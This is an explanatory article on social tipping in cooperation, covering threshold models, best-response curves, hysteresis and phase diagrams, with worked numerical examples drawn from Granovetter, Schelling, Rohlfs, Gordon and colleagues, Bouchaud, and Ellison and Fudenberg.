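# Sharp tipping between low and high adoption of cooperation when payoffs have thresholds and people differ

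## Two stable levels of adoption and the switch between them

Social tipping is a sudden shift in a large group between low and high levels of some behaviour after a small change in circumstances. It can happen when a behaviour benefits each person more as more people adopt it. A telephone is more useful to its owner when friends have telephones too, and a worker who strikes runs less risk in a large strike than in a small one. Under the same incentives, such a group can settle at either low or high participation, because each person's choice depends on how many others take part. *Group Cooperation Diverges onto Durable Low versus High Paths* (2025) reports that groups in 134 Honduran villages split in this way in public goods experiments, where people choose how much of their own money to put into a common pot.

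File-sharing networks show where the feedback comes from. Gnutella, a popular one around 2000, let users download files directly from one another's computers, and no central authority made them offer files in return. *Overcoming Free-Riding Behavior in Peer-to-Peer Systems* (Feldman and Chuang, 2005) reports that about 70% of users provided no files in 2000, while the top 1% provided about 37% of all the files. By 2005, 85% of users were free-riders.

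*Free-riding and whitewashing in peer-to-peer systems* (Feldman, Papadimitriou and colleagues, 2004) models users who differ in generosity and decide whether to contribute by comparing their generosity with the current cost of contributing. That cost is 1 divided by the share of users who contribute, so it is 2 when half of them do and 10 when only a tenth do. Every user who stops sharing therefore raises the cost for the rest, and some of them may stop as well. If average generosity is too low, the whole system collapses. Above that point, contributions rise with generosity, but by less and less. The Gnutella figures fit a network at a low level of sharing, but they don't show that the same network could also have settled at a high level, since 85% free-riding would also follow if most users never cared to share.

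### The payoff to cooperating

A *population game* has very many players, and each player's payoff depends on the shares of the population choosing each strategy, not on who chooses it. With two strategies, cooperating or not, the population can be described by a single number, the *adoption share* x, which is the fraction who cooperate. This number omits who cooperates, which can affect whether adoption lasts. *Jeffrey Rohlfs' 1974 Model of Facebook* (Schmalensee, 2011) gives the example of four people deciding whether to subscribe to a communications service. Persons 1 and 2 want to talk only to each other, and so do persons 3 and 4. At a low enough price, 1 and 2 can remain the only subscribers, but 1 and 3 cannot, although the adoption share is one half in both cases.

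A person who cooperates, rather than not, gains

b·g(x) + s − θ

and cooperates when this is positive. The function g(x) is a benefit that rises with the adoption share, and b is its size. The *common incentive* s is the part of the payoff that is the same for everyone and does not depend on x, such as a subsidy or the basic quality of a service. The *personal cost* θ is what cooperating costs a given person. Its distribution F, with mean μ and standard deviation σ, describes how people differ.

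The formula compares cooperating with not cooperating, so the only benefits that belong in it are those that non-cooperators miss. A *club benefit* goes only to those who cooperate, as a telephone network serves only its subscribers. A *public benefit* goes to everyone, so it cancels out of the comparison. Gnutella's files were a public benefit, since users could download without sharing. In the model by Feldman and colleagues, the feedback comes instead from the burden of contributing, which falls as more people contribute. This has the same effect on the choice as a benefit that rises with x. They also studied networks that give free-riders worse service. That penalty turns part of the public benefit into a club benefit, which does enter the comparison.

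### The best-response curve

If people expect a share x to cooperate, everyone whose personal cost is below s + b·g(x) will cooperate. F gives the fraction of people with costs up to any given level, so the share in the next period is

x next period = F(s + b·g(x)).

This is the *best-response curve*, which assumes that people react to the last share they saw and can easily change their minds. Granovetter and Soong (1986), in *Threshold Models of Interpersonal Effects in Consumer Demand*, needed no further assumptions to model shoppers who know only how many people bought in the previous period.

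In this example, b = 1, g(x) = x and s = 0, and personal costs follow a normal distribution with μ = 0.5 and σ = 0.25. A typical person's cost is then half of what the network is worth when everyone has joined. About 2% of people have costs below zero and would cooperate even alone, and about 2% have costs above 1 and would refuse even if everyone else joined.

On a graph, the horizontal axis is the share of people expected to cooperate, the vertical axis is the share who would then cooperate, and a 45-degree line marks where the two are equal. The best-response curve is S-shaped. It starts at 2%, just above the line, and drops below it at 3%. It then climbs steeply, crosses above the line at 50%, flattens out, and falls below the line again at 97%. The three crossings are the equilibria because they are the only points where as many people cooperate as everyone expected.

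Suppose that 45% cooperate today. The curve gives 42% for the next period, then 38%, 31%, 22%, 13%, 7%, 4% and 3%, where adoption settles. If 55% cooperate today, adoption instead rises through 58%, 62%, 69% and 78%, and eventually settles at 97%. The two stable levels, 3% and 97%, are the *low regime* and the *high regime*. The crossing at 50% is the *critical share*, the unstable adoption share, at a given s, below which adoption falls and above which it rises.

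The crossings differ in their *feedback slope*, the slope of the best-response curve. An equilibrium is stable where the slope is below 1, which means that the curve cuts the 45-degree line from above. At the low regime in this example the slope is about 0.27, so if one extra percentage point of people join by accident, only 0.27 of a point remains in the next period and 0.07 in the one after. At the critical share the slope is about 1.6, so the same accident grows to 1.6 points and then to about 2.5. Schmalensee adds that stable and unstable equilibria must alternate, because a curve that has dipped below the line can meet it again only by rising faster than the line does.

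### Two thresholds and two tipping points

Raising s makes cooperation more attractive at every x and lifts the whole curve. The crossings then move:

| Common incentive s | Low regime | Critical share | High regime |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.10 | 1% | none | none |
| −0.05 | 2% | 64% | 94% |
| 0 | 3% | 50% | 97% |
| 0.05 | 6% | 36% | 98% |
| 0.10 | none | none | 99% |

In the low regime, adoption rises slowly as the subsidy grows, from 3% at s = 0 to 17% when s is just above 0.09. There the low regime and the critical share merge and disappear, and adoption jumps to 99%. This value of 0.09 is the upward *tipping incentive*, the value of s at which one regime disappears and adoption must move to the other. The downward tipping incentive is about −0.09. Removing the subsidy therefore leaves adoption at 97%, and only a charge on cooperators of more than about 0.09 would return it to the low regime.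 This is *hysteresis*, meaning that reversing a jump takes a larger change in s than causing it did.

A *jump* is a discontinuous change in adoption of this sort, while *amplification* is a steep but continuous change. If σ is 0.5 and everything else stays the same, the feedback slope is below 1 everywhere, so there is a single equilibrium, and raising s from 0 to 0.05 moves adoption continuously from 50% to 67%. That is four times the effect the incentive would have if no one responded to changes in others' adoption (about 4 points).

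Writers on the subject use "tipping point" for both a tipping incentive, which is a value of s (a price or a subsidy), and a critical share, which is a proportion of people. Granovetter and Soong have both in one example. As the price of a new product falls, sales grow gradually until the low equilibrium vanishes, then jump to the whole population. The price at which they jump is a tipping incentive. At a somewhat higher price, where the low equilibrium still exists, confusion about how many others have bought can push sales past the unstable quantity, which is the critical share, and they then climb to the top with no change in price. The "tipping points" of 5% to 20% in *Tipping and the Dynamics of Segregation*, a study of American cities, are also critical shares. They are the minority shares of a neighbourhood's population beyond which white residents leave.

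"Threshold" also has two meanings here. The *payoff threshold* x* is the adoption share at which the collective benefit starts or jumps. If searches on a file-sharing network mostly fail until 30% of users share their files, and work well from then on, x* is 30%, and it is a property of the network. A *personal threshold* is the adoption share at which a given person switches to cooperating. In the worked example, a person with θ = 0.4 switches at 40%, and a common incentive of 0.05 lowers that to 35%. People can have different personal thresholds even when there is no payoff threshold, as in that example, where the benefit grows evenly with x.

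The file-sharing case with x* = 30% shows how the two are connected. People whose cost is below s will share files whatever others do, and people whose cost is above s + b never will. Everyone in between has the same personal threshold, 30%, even though their costs differ. "Threshold" can also mean a critical share, as in *Efficiency of cooperation incentives in evolutionary population games under payoff-observation errors* (2026), where it is the unstable equilibrium between two stable ones.

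### A crowd of one hundred

*Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978), by the sociologist Mark Granovetter, contains the best-known example of how much the exact mix of personal thresholds can matter. In the example, 100 people are in a square where a riot might start. Joining is safer when more people have joined, and each person has a threshold, the number of others who must be rioting before that person joins. The thresholds run from 0 to 99, with one person at each. The person with threshold 0 breaks a window, which brings in the person with threshold 1. Those two bring in the person with threshold 2, and so on until all 100 are rioting.

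If the person with threshold 1 is replaced by another person with threshold 2, the first person still breaks a window, but nobody is willing to be second, and the riot ends with one rioter. The average threshold rises from 49.5 to 49.51.

The best-response curve shows this fragility. In the first crowd, when n people are rioting, n + 1 are willing to, so the curve stays one person above the 45-degree line until all 100 are rioting. The replacement lowers the curve by one person at n = 1, where it now touches the line, and leaves the rest unchanged. If a second person joined the riot by mistake, both people with threshold 2 would be willing to take part, and the riot would grow to 100.

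Granovetter concluded that outcomes are poor evidence of what people are like. Newspapers would report a crowd of radicals in the first case and a lone troublemaker among solid citizens in the second. He also considered crowds of 100 people drawn at random from a large city with thresholds spread evenly from 0% to 99%. The chance that a crowd contains nobody with threshold 0 is 0.37, and the chance that it contains one such person but nobody with threshold 1 is 0.14. So in just over half of these crowds at most one person riots, though the city's mix of people never changes. In simulations where friends had more influence than strangers, the riot of 100 usually shrank to a single rioter, while the second crowd's riot rarely grew beyond five or ten people.

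An even spread of thresholds is an extreme case because the curve stays within one person of the line over its whole length. In the S-shaped example above, replacing one person in a hundred would barely move the regimes. Granovetter also found a jump with normally distributed thresholds, but only near one critical value of the standard deviation.

### Where the models came from

According to *Notes for a history of the critical mass model*, Herbert Simon published a model with most of these parts in 1954, on voters who react to election forecasts. The main line of work began with the economist Thomas Schelling's studies of racial segregation. *Models of Segregation* (Schelling 1969) examined how white residents with different tolerances leave a neighbourhood as its make-up changes, and found that no important discontinuity had to occur at 20% black residents, the commonly accepted figure.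 *Dynamic Models of Segregation* (Schelling 1971) developed the analysis further. *Hockey Helmets, Concealed Weapons, and Daylight Saving* (Schelling 1973) extended it to either-or choices in general, starting from hockey players who thought it foolish to play without a helmet but did so because the others did. In that paper, Schelling drew a best-response curve, called "Induced Right Choice", against the 45-degree line. He warned that the same curve can arise from people who differ in their costs or from people who differ in how much they gain from others' participation, and that it gives the possible equilibria without showing how well off anyone is at them.

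Jeffrey Rohlfs, at Bell Laboratories, found the same structure in 1974 while studying how to launch a video communications service. In his model, a person subscribes when f·w is at least the price p, where f is the share already subscribing and w is that person's own valuation of the service. If valuations are spread evenly between 0 and 1, a price of 0.16 gives equilibria at 0%, 20% and 80%. Rohlfs called the unstable one, 20%, the critical mass. At any price above 0.25 the only equilibrium is 0%, although Schmalensee points out that three quarters of the population would pay more than 0.25 if everyone subscribed.

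Schelling's main finding was that several equilibria can coexist. In 1978, Granovetter studied the level of adoption a group reaches when it starts with no adopters, and found that a slight shift in the group's make-up can change that level drastically.

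## Theory: when a small change in incentives causes a jump

In the previous section's worked example, a group whose personal costs had a standard deviation of 0.25 jumped between two regimes, while a group with a standard deviation of 0.5 changed smoothly. A short calculation gives the standard deviation that separates these two cases and the incentives at which a regime disappears. It assumes that costs are normally distributed and that every additional cooperator adds equally to the benefit, which is the smooth case g(x) = x. Benefits that start only above a payoff threshold need separate treatment.

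### Calculating the tipping incentives

At an equilibrium, everyone whose personal cost is below s + bx cooperates. Take the person who is exactly indifferent, with a cost of s + bx, and let z be the number of standard deviations by which that cost exceeds the average:

z = (s + bx − μ)/σ

The share of people with a lower cost is Φ(z), the area under the standard bell curve to the left of z. The share who cooperate is therefore x = Φ(z). Setting b = 1 and rearranging gives

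s − μ = σz − Φ(z).

This equation is easiest to solve for the incentive s, because each adoption share is supported by only one incentive, while one incentive may support several shares. So one can choose z, read off the share Φ(z) and calculate s. *Discrete Choices under Social Influence* (Gordon, Nadal and colleagues, 2007) does the same for a market by finding the price at which exactly a given fraction of customers would buy.

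Raising z brings in people with higher costs, which raises the required incentive at a rate of σ. It also brings in more people, at a rate of φ(z), the height of the bell curve at z, which lowers the required incentive at the same rate. The required incentive therefore changes at a net rate of σ − φ(z). Where this rate is positive, more adoption requires a larger incentive, and the equilibrium is stable. Where it is negative, more adoption goes with a smaller incentive, and the equilibrium is one of the unstable critical shares. The feedback slope is φ(z)/σ, so the change from stable to unstable occurs where that slope reaches 1, at φ(z) = σ, and a regime disappears there.

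The bell curve φ(z) peaks at z = 0, where it is about 0.399. If σ is larger than this, φ(z) never equals σ, and each incentive has only one equilibrium. If σ is smaller, φ(z) equals σ at z = ±√(−2 ln(2.507σ)), and each of these two points gives a tipping incentive. For other values of b, σ/b replaces σ, so a jump is possible only if σ is below about 0.399b.

### Going up and coming back

Suppose that μ = 1 and σ = 0.25, so that the average person's cost equals the whole benefit of universal cooperation. The bell curve has a height of 0.25 at z = −0.967 and z = 0.967. At the lower point, 17% of people cooperate, and the incentive is

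s = 1 − 0.2417 − 0.1668 = 0.5915.

Above this value the low regime does not exist, and adoption jumps from 17% to 99%. At the upper point, 83% cooperate, and the incentive is

s = 1 + 0.2417 − 0.8332 = 0.4085.

When the incentive s drops below 0.41, the high regime no longer exists and adoption falls from 83% to 1%. The two tipping incentives, 0.59 and 0.41, are each 0.5 higher than in the earlier example (0.09 and −0.09) because μ is 0.5 higher and only the difference s − μ enters the equation.

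The gap between 0.4085 and 0.5915 is the hysteresis, and it exists because the jump and the collapse start with different people. Adoption jumps when the incentive is high enough to bring in a person at the 17th percentile of costs, who has θ = 0.758. The other cooperators supply only 0.167 of that, and the incentive must cover the rest. Adoption collapses when the incentive is too low to keep in a person at the 83rd percentile, who has θ = 1.242. The other cooperators supply 0.833 of this much higher cost, so an incentive of 0.4085 is enough to keep this person in. If a subsidy rises from 0.5 to 0.6, stays there long enough and then returns to 0.5, adoption goes from 3% to 97% and remains there.

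The subsidy may need to last many periods, because adoption can take that long to move from one equilibrium to the other. Suppose that s rises from 0.5 to 0.6 at once and that people respond in each period to the previous period's adoption share. Adoption reaches 18% after 10 periods and 29% after 17, then climbs to 95% by period 23. Growth is slow around 17%, where the best-response curve lies only just above the 45-degree line and each period adds about one percentage point. If the subsidy ended before adoption passed 50%, the critical share at s = 0.5, it would fall back to 3%.

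### A steep response without a jump

Now let σ be 0.45 and keep everything else the same. This is above 0.399, so there is one equilibrium at every incentive and adoption doesn't jump, though it still responds very steeply. From the equation, adoption changes with s at a rate of φ(z)/(σ − φ(z)), which at s = 0.5 is 0.399/(0.45 − 0.399), or about 7.8. Raising s by 0.01 there adds about 7 percentage points of adoption. The same increase would add 0.9 of a point if nobody reacted to anyone else.

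| Common incentive s | σ = 0.25, s rising | σ = 0.25, s falling | σ = 0.45, either direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 1% | 1% | 17% |
| 0.45 | 2% | 94% | 26% |
| 0.50 | 3% | 97% | 50% |
| 0.55 | 6% | 98% | 74% |
| 0.60 | 99% | 99% | 83% |

The third and fourth columns show the practical difference between a jump and amplification. With σ = 0.45, raising the subsidy from 0.5 to 0.6 increases adoption from 50% to 83%, but adoption falls back to 50% when the subsidy returns to 0.5. With σ = 0.25, the extra adoption remains after the subsidy returns to 0.5.

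A strong response to a small subsidy does not show whether adoption is about to jump or is only rising steeply. In the group with σ = 0.25, when s is 0.59 and adoption is 14%, adoption changes with s at a rate of about 8.4 and is about to jump by more than 80 points. The group that never jumps has a similar rate, 7.8, at its steepest point.

Reversing the incentive is a better test, but it is weak when σ is only slightly below the limit. With σ = 0.39, adoption jumps from 42% to 67% as s rises, and the tipping incentives are 0.5013 on the way up and 0.4987 on the way down. An experimenter who moved s back and forth between 0.495 and 0.505 would see a jump in both directions but miss the hysteresis, which appears only between the two tipping incentives. At s = 0.5, adoption is about 36% on the way up and 64% on the way down. Gordon and colleagues derive the general pattern by analysing the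 equation near its critical point. As the strength of social influence rises past the critical value, the range of adoption shares that no stable equilibrium can occupy grows with the square root of the excess, and the gap between the tipping incentives grows with its 3/2 power. For small excesses the square root is much larger, so a sizeable jump comes with very little hysteresis.

### The ratio that decides, and a map of the outcomes

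Gordon and colleagues study customers who differ in what they would pay for a good and who value it more when more people buy it. Their model has the same form as the one here, with b as the strength of social influence and s − μ as the average valuation minus the price. They find that b/σ, the ratio of social influence to the spread of preferences, determines whether adoption changes smoothly or jumps. For any distribution of costs with a single peak, two regimes become possible when this ratio exceeds 1 divided by the peak's height, with the distribution rescaled to a standard deviation of 1.

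The shape of the distribution therefore matters as well as its spread:

| Distribution of personal costs | Critical b/σ | Largest σ that allows a jump, if b = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform (even between two limits) | 3.46 | 0.289 |
| Normal | 2.51 | 0.399 |
| Symmetric triangular | 2.45 | 0.408 |
| Logistic | 2.21 | 0.453 |

A logistic distribution looks much like a normal one but has a sharper peak and heavier tails. If costs follow a logistic distribution with σ = 0.45, adoption would jump from 46% to 59%, whereas normally distributed costs with the same mean and standard deviation give no jump. When σ is this close to the limit beyond which jumps disappear, estimating it is not enough to tell whether adoption will jump.

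Gordon and colleagues summarise their results in a *phase diagram*, a map of which combinations of conditions allow one regime and which allow two. The horizontal axis is b/σ, and the vertical axis is (s − μ)/σ, the net incentive that an average person would have if nobody else cooperated. On the left of the map, where social influence is weak, there is only one equilibrium. When costs are normally distributed, a wedge opens at b/σ = 2.51, then widens and slopes downwards to the right. Both regimes exist inside the wedge, only the high regime exists above it, and only the low regime exists below it.

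Raising s moves a group straight up this map. The group with σ = 0.45 is at b/σ = 2.22, to the left of the wedge, so it never crosses a boundary. The group with σ = 0.25 is at b/σ = 4. It enters the wedge from below at a height of −2.37, where the high regime first becomes possible, but stays in the low regime until it leaves through the top at −1.63, where it jumps to the high regime. When s falls again, the group stays in the high regime until it reaches the lower boundary at −2.37, where it jumps back.

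Gordon and colleagues prove that the slope of each boundary is minus the adoption share at which the regime disappears there. At b/σ = 4, the upper boundary has a slope of −0.17 and the lower one a slope of −0.83. The slopes differ because a stronger benefit b is worth more when more people provide it. If b rises from 1 to 1.1, with μ = 1 and σ = 0.25, the upward tipping incentive falls only from 0.592 to 0.576, but the downward one falls from 0.409 to 0.324. Making a network more valuable per member therefore helps it start only a little, but does much more to keep it from collapsing.

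The general form of the map depends only on how many peaks the distribution has, whether it is smooth, and whether costs have upper and lower limits. Any smooth distribution with one peak gives a single wedge with a pointed tip. Limits on costs add two lines to the map, one below which nobody cooperates and one above which everybody does. The wedge remains even when the tails are so heavy that the variance is infinite, but σ must then stand for another measure of width.

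More peaks in the distribution of costs can produce more stable levels of adoption. Suppose that b = 1 and that half of a population has a cost of 0.7 and the other half a cost of 1.3. Zero cooperation is stable for s below 0.7, cooperation by only the low-cost half is stable for s between 0.2 and 0.8, and full cooperation is stable for s above 0.3. All three are stable for s between 0.3 and 0.7. As s rises from zero, adoption jumps to 50% at 0.7 and to 100% at 0.8. As s falls again, adoption drops to 50% at 0.3 and to zero at 0.2. Such a group tips in stages, so a halt at 50% would be weak evidence about whether a further increase in s could complete the change.

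When more than one regime is possible and the benefit is a club benefit, nobody is worse off in the regime with the most cooperation. Gordon and colleagues reason that people who would cooperate in either a low or a high regime gain more when more others cooperate, people who cooperate only in the high regime gain something instead of nothing, and everyone else gains nothing in either regime.

### Random choices and lasting differences

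In the model so far, each person has a fixed cost and always makes the same choice in the same circumstances. The economists Brock and Durlauf, in *Discrete Choice with Social Interactions I*, instead model choices that contain a random element. They count cooperating as +1 and not cooperating as −1, so the average choice m is 2x − 1 and runs from −1 to 1. In equilibrium,

m = tanh[β(h + Jm)],

where h is the private incentive to cooperate, J is the strength of social influence, and β measures how closely people's choices follow their incentives. When β is near zero, people choose almost at random. The function tanh is an S-shaped curve with a slope of 1 at its centre, so the right-hand side has a maximum slope of βJ, and there can be several equilibria only when βJ exceeds 1.

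Even then, there are three solutions only when h is close to zero. With β = 1 and J = 1.5, h must be between −0.21 and 0.21. At h = 0, the two stable solutions have adoption shares of 7% and 93%.

The same critical point appears in the literature with different constants because writers use different conventions. Bouchaud (2013), in *Crises and collective socio-economic phenomena*, has βJ = 2 where Brock and Durlauf have βJ = 1, because he counts the whole difference in payoff between the two choices as the incentive and Brock and Durlauf count half of it. With the payoff written as s + bx − μ, the condition becomes βb = 4. The randomness in this model follows a logistic distribution with a standard deviation of about 1.81/β, so βb = 4 is equivalent to b/σ = 2.205, the logistic value in the table above. Bouchaud also gives a constant of about 2.5 for normally distributed preferences. That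 is the right value for b/σ, but his J is half of b, and his own condition for the critical point gives J/σ = 1.25.

Randomness and fixed differences thus seem to do the same job, and Gordon and colleagues set out when they really do. The two models give the same curve of adoption against s if three conditions hold:

- The probability that a person chooses to cooperate at a given incentive equals the fraction of people who would cooperate at that incentive in the model with fixed costs.
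- People repeatedly respond to the share they last observed.
- The population is so large that chance fluctuations in the total vanish.

They add that the models agree essentially only under these conditions. Even then, individual behaviour differs. At 50% adoption, the same half of the population cooperates every time if costs are fixed, whereas each person cooperates half the time if people are identical and choose at random. Telling the two apart requires records that follow the same people over time, because the adoption shares are the same. In a small population the difference also affects total adoption, because random choices can by chance carry it past the critical share while s stays the same. With fixed costs, adoption stays where it is if people respond to the last share they saw.

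Real groups presumably have both randomness in choices and differences in preferences. Bouchaud plots the amount of randomness against the spread of preferences, and a single boundary encloses the region where jumps occur. Enough of either one removes the jump, and so can moderate amounts of both. For instance, if costs have a standard deviation of 0.25 and each choice adds an independent normal error with a standard deviation of 0.35, the combined standard deviation is 0.43. This exceeds the limit of 0.399 for a jump when b = 1, although either source of variation alone would leave a jump possible.

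### The magnet model and its avalanches

Physicists had already used the same equation for magnets. In the *random-field Ising model*, each atom in an impure magnet points up or down depending on the external magnetic field, a local disturbance particular to that atom, and the pull of other atoms. In the corresponding model of choice, the common incentive replaces the external field, personal cost replaces the local disturbance, and the benefit of others' cooperation replaces the pull of other atoms. Michard and Bouchaud, in *Theory of collective opinion shifts*, use the model for decisions such as whether to buy a mobile phone. Below a critical strength of imitation, average opinion follows the common incentive smoothly, though faster than it would without imitation. Above that strength, a gradual change in the incentive produces a sudden swing. They also predict how the peak speed of a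 smooth change depends on its duration, and compare this prediction with data.

The magnet model also describes how a change spreads through a large but finite group. When one person starts to cooperate, the gain from cooperating rises by b/N for each of the N people in the group. This makes people switch if they were close enough to indifference, and Bouchaud calculates that their average number equals the feedback slope, n. Each of them in turn causes n more people to switch on average. If n is below 1, one initial switch therefore leads to an average of 1/(1 − n) switches in total, a chain that Bouchaud calls an avalanche.

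In the group with σ = 0.45 at s = 0.5, n is 0.89 and the average avalanche has about nine people. Most avalanches are much smaller and a few are much larger, because their sizes follow a power law up to the order of 1/(1 − n)², which is roughly a hundred here. In the low regime of the group with σ = 0.25, n rises from 0.27 at s = 0.5 to 0.47 at s = 0.55 and 0.89 at s = 0.59. It reaches 1 at the tipping incentive, where an avalanche can spread through the whole population. In Granovetter's crowd of 100 potential rioters, the feedback slope is 1 at every level of participation, which is why replacing one person could end the riot.

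All of this assumes that people respond to the adoption share in the whole population. Bouchaud argues that this is realistic when the total is public, as with book sales or opinion polls. Jumps are harder to get when people respond only to their neighbours. He reports that on a branching network, no strength of influence produces a jump if each person has two or three neighbours, but a jump is possible with four or more. On a square grid, each neighbour's influence has to be about 1.56σ, or 6.2σ in total for the four neighbours. That is about five times the 1.25σ that suffices when everyone responds to the whole population. On a three-dimensional grid, with six neighbours, the total is about 2.8σ. A group whose members mostly watch the people around them therefore tips less easily than the condition σ < 0.399b implies.

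### When an even split can last

In the models above, the critical share is an unstable equilibrium, which the smallest departure upsets. Economists long thought competition between marketplaces worked the same way. If bigger markets serve traders better, everyone would rather be in a market with 51% of the traders than in one with 49%, so an even split should be unstable.

Ellison and Fudenberg (2003), in *Knife-Edge or Plateau*, show that this conclusion often fails when a market has two sides, such as buyers and sellers or firms and workers. The larger market works better, but a newcomer adds to the competition on their own side of it. Economists had ignored this added competition because its effect shrinks as the market grows. Ellison and Fudenberg point out that the advantage of the larger market shrinks too, typically at the same rate, so a model cannot ignore one and keep the other.

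Their treatment of a model by Paul Krugman shows how this works. Firms in one industry choose between two towns. A firm in a town with many others can hire more workers in a good year without driving wages up much. Suppose that N₁ firms are in the smaller town and N₂ in the larger one, with the same number of workers per firm in both. By moving to the larger town, a firm gains e(1/N₁ − 1/N₂) from its size, where e measures how much the firm benefits from a flexible supply of labour. Its arrival also raises wages there, which costs it about c/N₂. It stays where it is if the cost is at least as large as the gain:

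c·N₁ ≥ e·(N₂ − N₁)

Only the relative sizes of the towns matter, so the result holds however large the industry becomes. With 10 firms, 40 workers and Ellison and Fudenberg's illustrative values, e is 2, c is 4, and the smaller town needs about a quarter of the firms. Any split that gives each town at least 3 firms is an equilibrium. Ellison and Fudenberg call such a range a plateau. Tipping still occurs, but only when the smaller town falls below the plateau's edge and loses its firms. In their model of competing securities exchanges, the plateau runs from about 27% to 73% of traders.

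As evidence, they cite the 219 large plants that made upholstered furniture in the United States in 2000. North Carolina had 74, Mississippi 52 and California 27, while 19 states had none. A plateau would produce this pattern of several centres of different sizes and many states without plants. They argue that local demand cannot explain the plants in Mississippi and that North Carolina was not too crowded to take more, since the industry employed less than 1% of the state's workforce. But they do not estimate e and c for the industry, so the figures do not test how wide its plateau should be.

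Ellison and Fudenberg describe limits to this result. If the advantage of size grows without bound, as when every additional product makes shoppers better off, the plateau typically shrinks to a knife-edge. The theorem also does not cover cases where newcomers impose no cost on their own side. The payoff b·x is such a case, because an extra cooperator only helps the others. The advantage of a large group also depends on its share of the population, so it does not shrink as the population grows. The critical share of a telephone network remains a knife-edge.

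A plateau also gives little protection against a difference in the common incentive. The forces that keep a trader in the smaller market are of order 1/N, so they are tiny when there are thousands of traders. If the larger market cut its fees by the same fixed amount for buyers and sellers, the cut would outweigh these forces once N was large enough, and the smaller market would lose both buyers and sellers.

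## Theory: benefits that start only above a critical level of cooperation

When the benefit grows evenly with adoption, adoption can jump only if people are similar enough, with σ below about 0.399b for normally distributed costs. Other benefits start only once enough people cooperate. For example, a file-sharing network may be useless until enough people share files, and a clinic may be unable to change its booking system until most of its doctors work in the new way. If the benefit starts abruptly at a payoff threshold x*, adoption can jump no matter how much people differ.

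### A club benefit that switches on

Suppose that cooperators receive a club benefit b only when the adoption share is at least x*. If people expect a share below x*, only those with costs below s cooperate, and adoption is F(s). That expectation is correct if F(s) is below x*. If people expect a share of at least x*, everyone with a cost below s + b cooperates, and adoption is F(s + b). That expectation is correct if F(s + b) is at least x*.

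Let F⁻¹(x*) be the cost of the person who stands exactly at the fraction x* when everyone lines up from the lowest cost to the highest. The low regime then ends at

s = F⁻¹(x*),

and the high regime ends at

s = F⁻¹(x*) − b.

Both regimes exist between these two tipping incentives, so the hysteresis window is exactly b wide for any distribution of costs. The same person starts both transitions, joining when the incentive alone covers their cost and leaving when the incentive and the benefit together no longer do. With the smooth benefit, different people started the two transitions.

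With mean cost μ = 1, standard deviation σ = 0.25, benefit b = 0.5 and critical level x* = 0.3, the person at the 30th percentile has a cost of 0.869. Adoption therefore jumps from 30% to 93% when the incentive s reaches 0.869, and collapses from 30% to about 1% when s falls below 0.369. A smooth benefit of the same size would cause no jump in this group, because σ = 0.25 is above 0.399 × 0.5 = 0.20. If σ were 1, the jump and the collapse would still occur at incentives 0.5 apart, but adoption would jump only from 30% to 49%, at a lower incentive of 0.476.

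With a smooth benefit, adoption responds more and more strongly to s as s approaches the tipping incentive. This warning sign is absent with a step benefit, because a few more cooperators change nobody's payoff unless they carry the group across x*, so the feedback slope is zero in both regimes. In the example, raising s from 0.85 to 0.86 adds 1.3 percentage points of adoption, and raising it from 0.86 to 0.87 adds 64.

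The critical share is 30% everywhere inside the window. A larger subsidy raises the share from which a push starts, from 2% at s = 0.5 to 21% at s = 0.8. It doesn't lower the share that the push must reach, although it does when the benefit is smooth. As the subsidy falls, the share of people cooperating in the high regime drops from 88% at s = 0.8 to 50% at s = 0.5 and 34% at s = 0.4 before the regime ends.

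### How abrupt the benefit has to be

Few real benefits start at one exact share. A logistic curve gives a gradual start:

g(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−k(x − x*))).

Here k measures how steeply the benefit rises. It goes from 10% to 90% of its full size over a range of adoption about 4.4/k wide, centred on x*. The feedback slope is now the slope of b·g(x) multiplied by the density of people at the margin (φ(z)/σ for normally distributed costs). A jump is possible if this product exceeds 1 at some adoption share. In the example, that requires k above about 5.5.

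| Steepness k | Benefit rises from 10% to 90% between | Adoption jumps at | Adoption collapses at |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact step | 30% and 30% | s = 0.869, from 30% to 93% | s = 0.369, from 30% to 1% |
| 20 | 19% and 41% | s = 0.731, from 19% to 82% | s = 0.490, from 43% to 2% |
| 10 | 8% and 52% | s = 0.656, from 19% to 72% | s = 0.558, from 48% to 5% |
| 5 | nearly the whole range | no jump | no collapse |

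Even a benefit that builds up gradually, between 8% and 52% adoption, produces a jump of more than 50 points. Its hysteresis window is 0.10 wide, a fifth of the width for an exact step. The gradual start makes the high regime easier to reach, because some of the benefit arrives early, and easier to lose, because some of it disappears before adoption has fallen to x*.

Uncertainty about where the threshold lies smooths the step in the same way. If everyone holds the same beliefs about x*, and G(x) is the probability they assign to x* being at or below x, then the benefit they expect at adoption share x is b·G(x), even if the true benefit is an exact step. If G is a logistic curve, the table applies unchanged. A steepness of 20 corresponds to beliefs with a standard deviation of 9 percentage points, and the jump in this example disappears when the standard deviation exceeds about 33 points.

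Uncertainty smooths the step only if people must choose before they can see whether the benefit has started. If 19% of people cooperate and everyone can see that there is no benefit, they know that another period at 19% will bring none either, and the step becomes sharp again. Uncertainty is more likely to matter for a single decision whose result comes later, such as a pledge towards a project, than for a service that people try every day.

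### A public benefit and the pivotal contributor

A public benefit affects a person's choice to contribute only if their contribution would bring the number of contributors up to the threshold. Such a person is *pivotal* and gains the whole benefit by contributing. In a population of millions, the chance of being pivotal is negligible, so a public benefit can sustain contributions only in smaller groups.

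The standard model therefore takes a large population and forms groups of N people from it at random. If at least M members of a group contribute, everyone in the group receives b. Each contributor pays c whatever happens. In the notation used so far, s is 0 and everyone has the same personal cost, θ = c. A person gains from contributing only if exactly M − 1 of the N − 1 others contribute, so the expected gain is

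b·C(N−1, M−1)·x^(M−1)·(1−x)^(N−M) − c,

where C(N−1, M−1) is the number of ways to choose M − 1 people from N − 1. Models of this kind usually assume *replicator dynamics*, in which people copy those who do better. Cooperation then spreads when the expected gain is positive and shrinks when it is negative.

With N = 5 and M = 3, the gain is 6x²(1−x)²·b − c. If c is 0.24b, the gain is zero when x is 28% or 72%, and positive in between. Below the critical share of 28%, cooperation falls to 0%. Above it, cooperation moves to 72% and stays there, because beyond that share too many contributions are superfluous.

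A person's contribution determines whether the group reaches the threshold 24% of the time, both when 28% of people contribute and when 72% do. At 28%, the contribution is wasted 69% of the time because too few others contribute, while at 72% it is unnecessary 69% of the time because enough others do. At the higher rate, 87% of groups reach the threshold.

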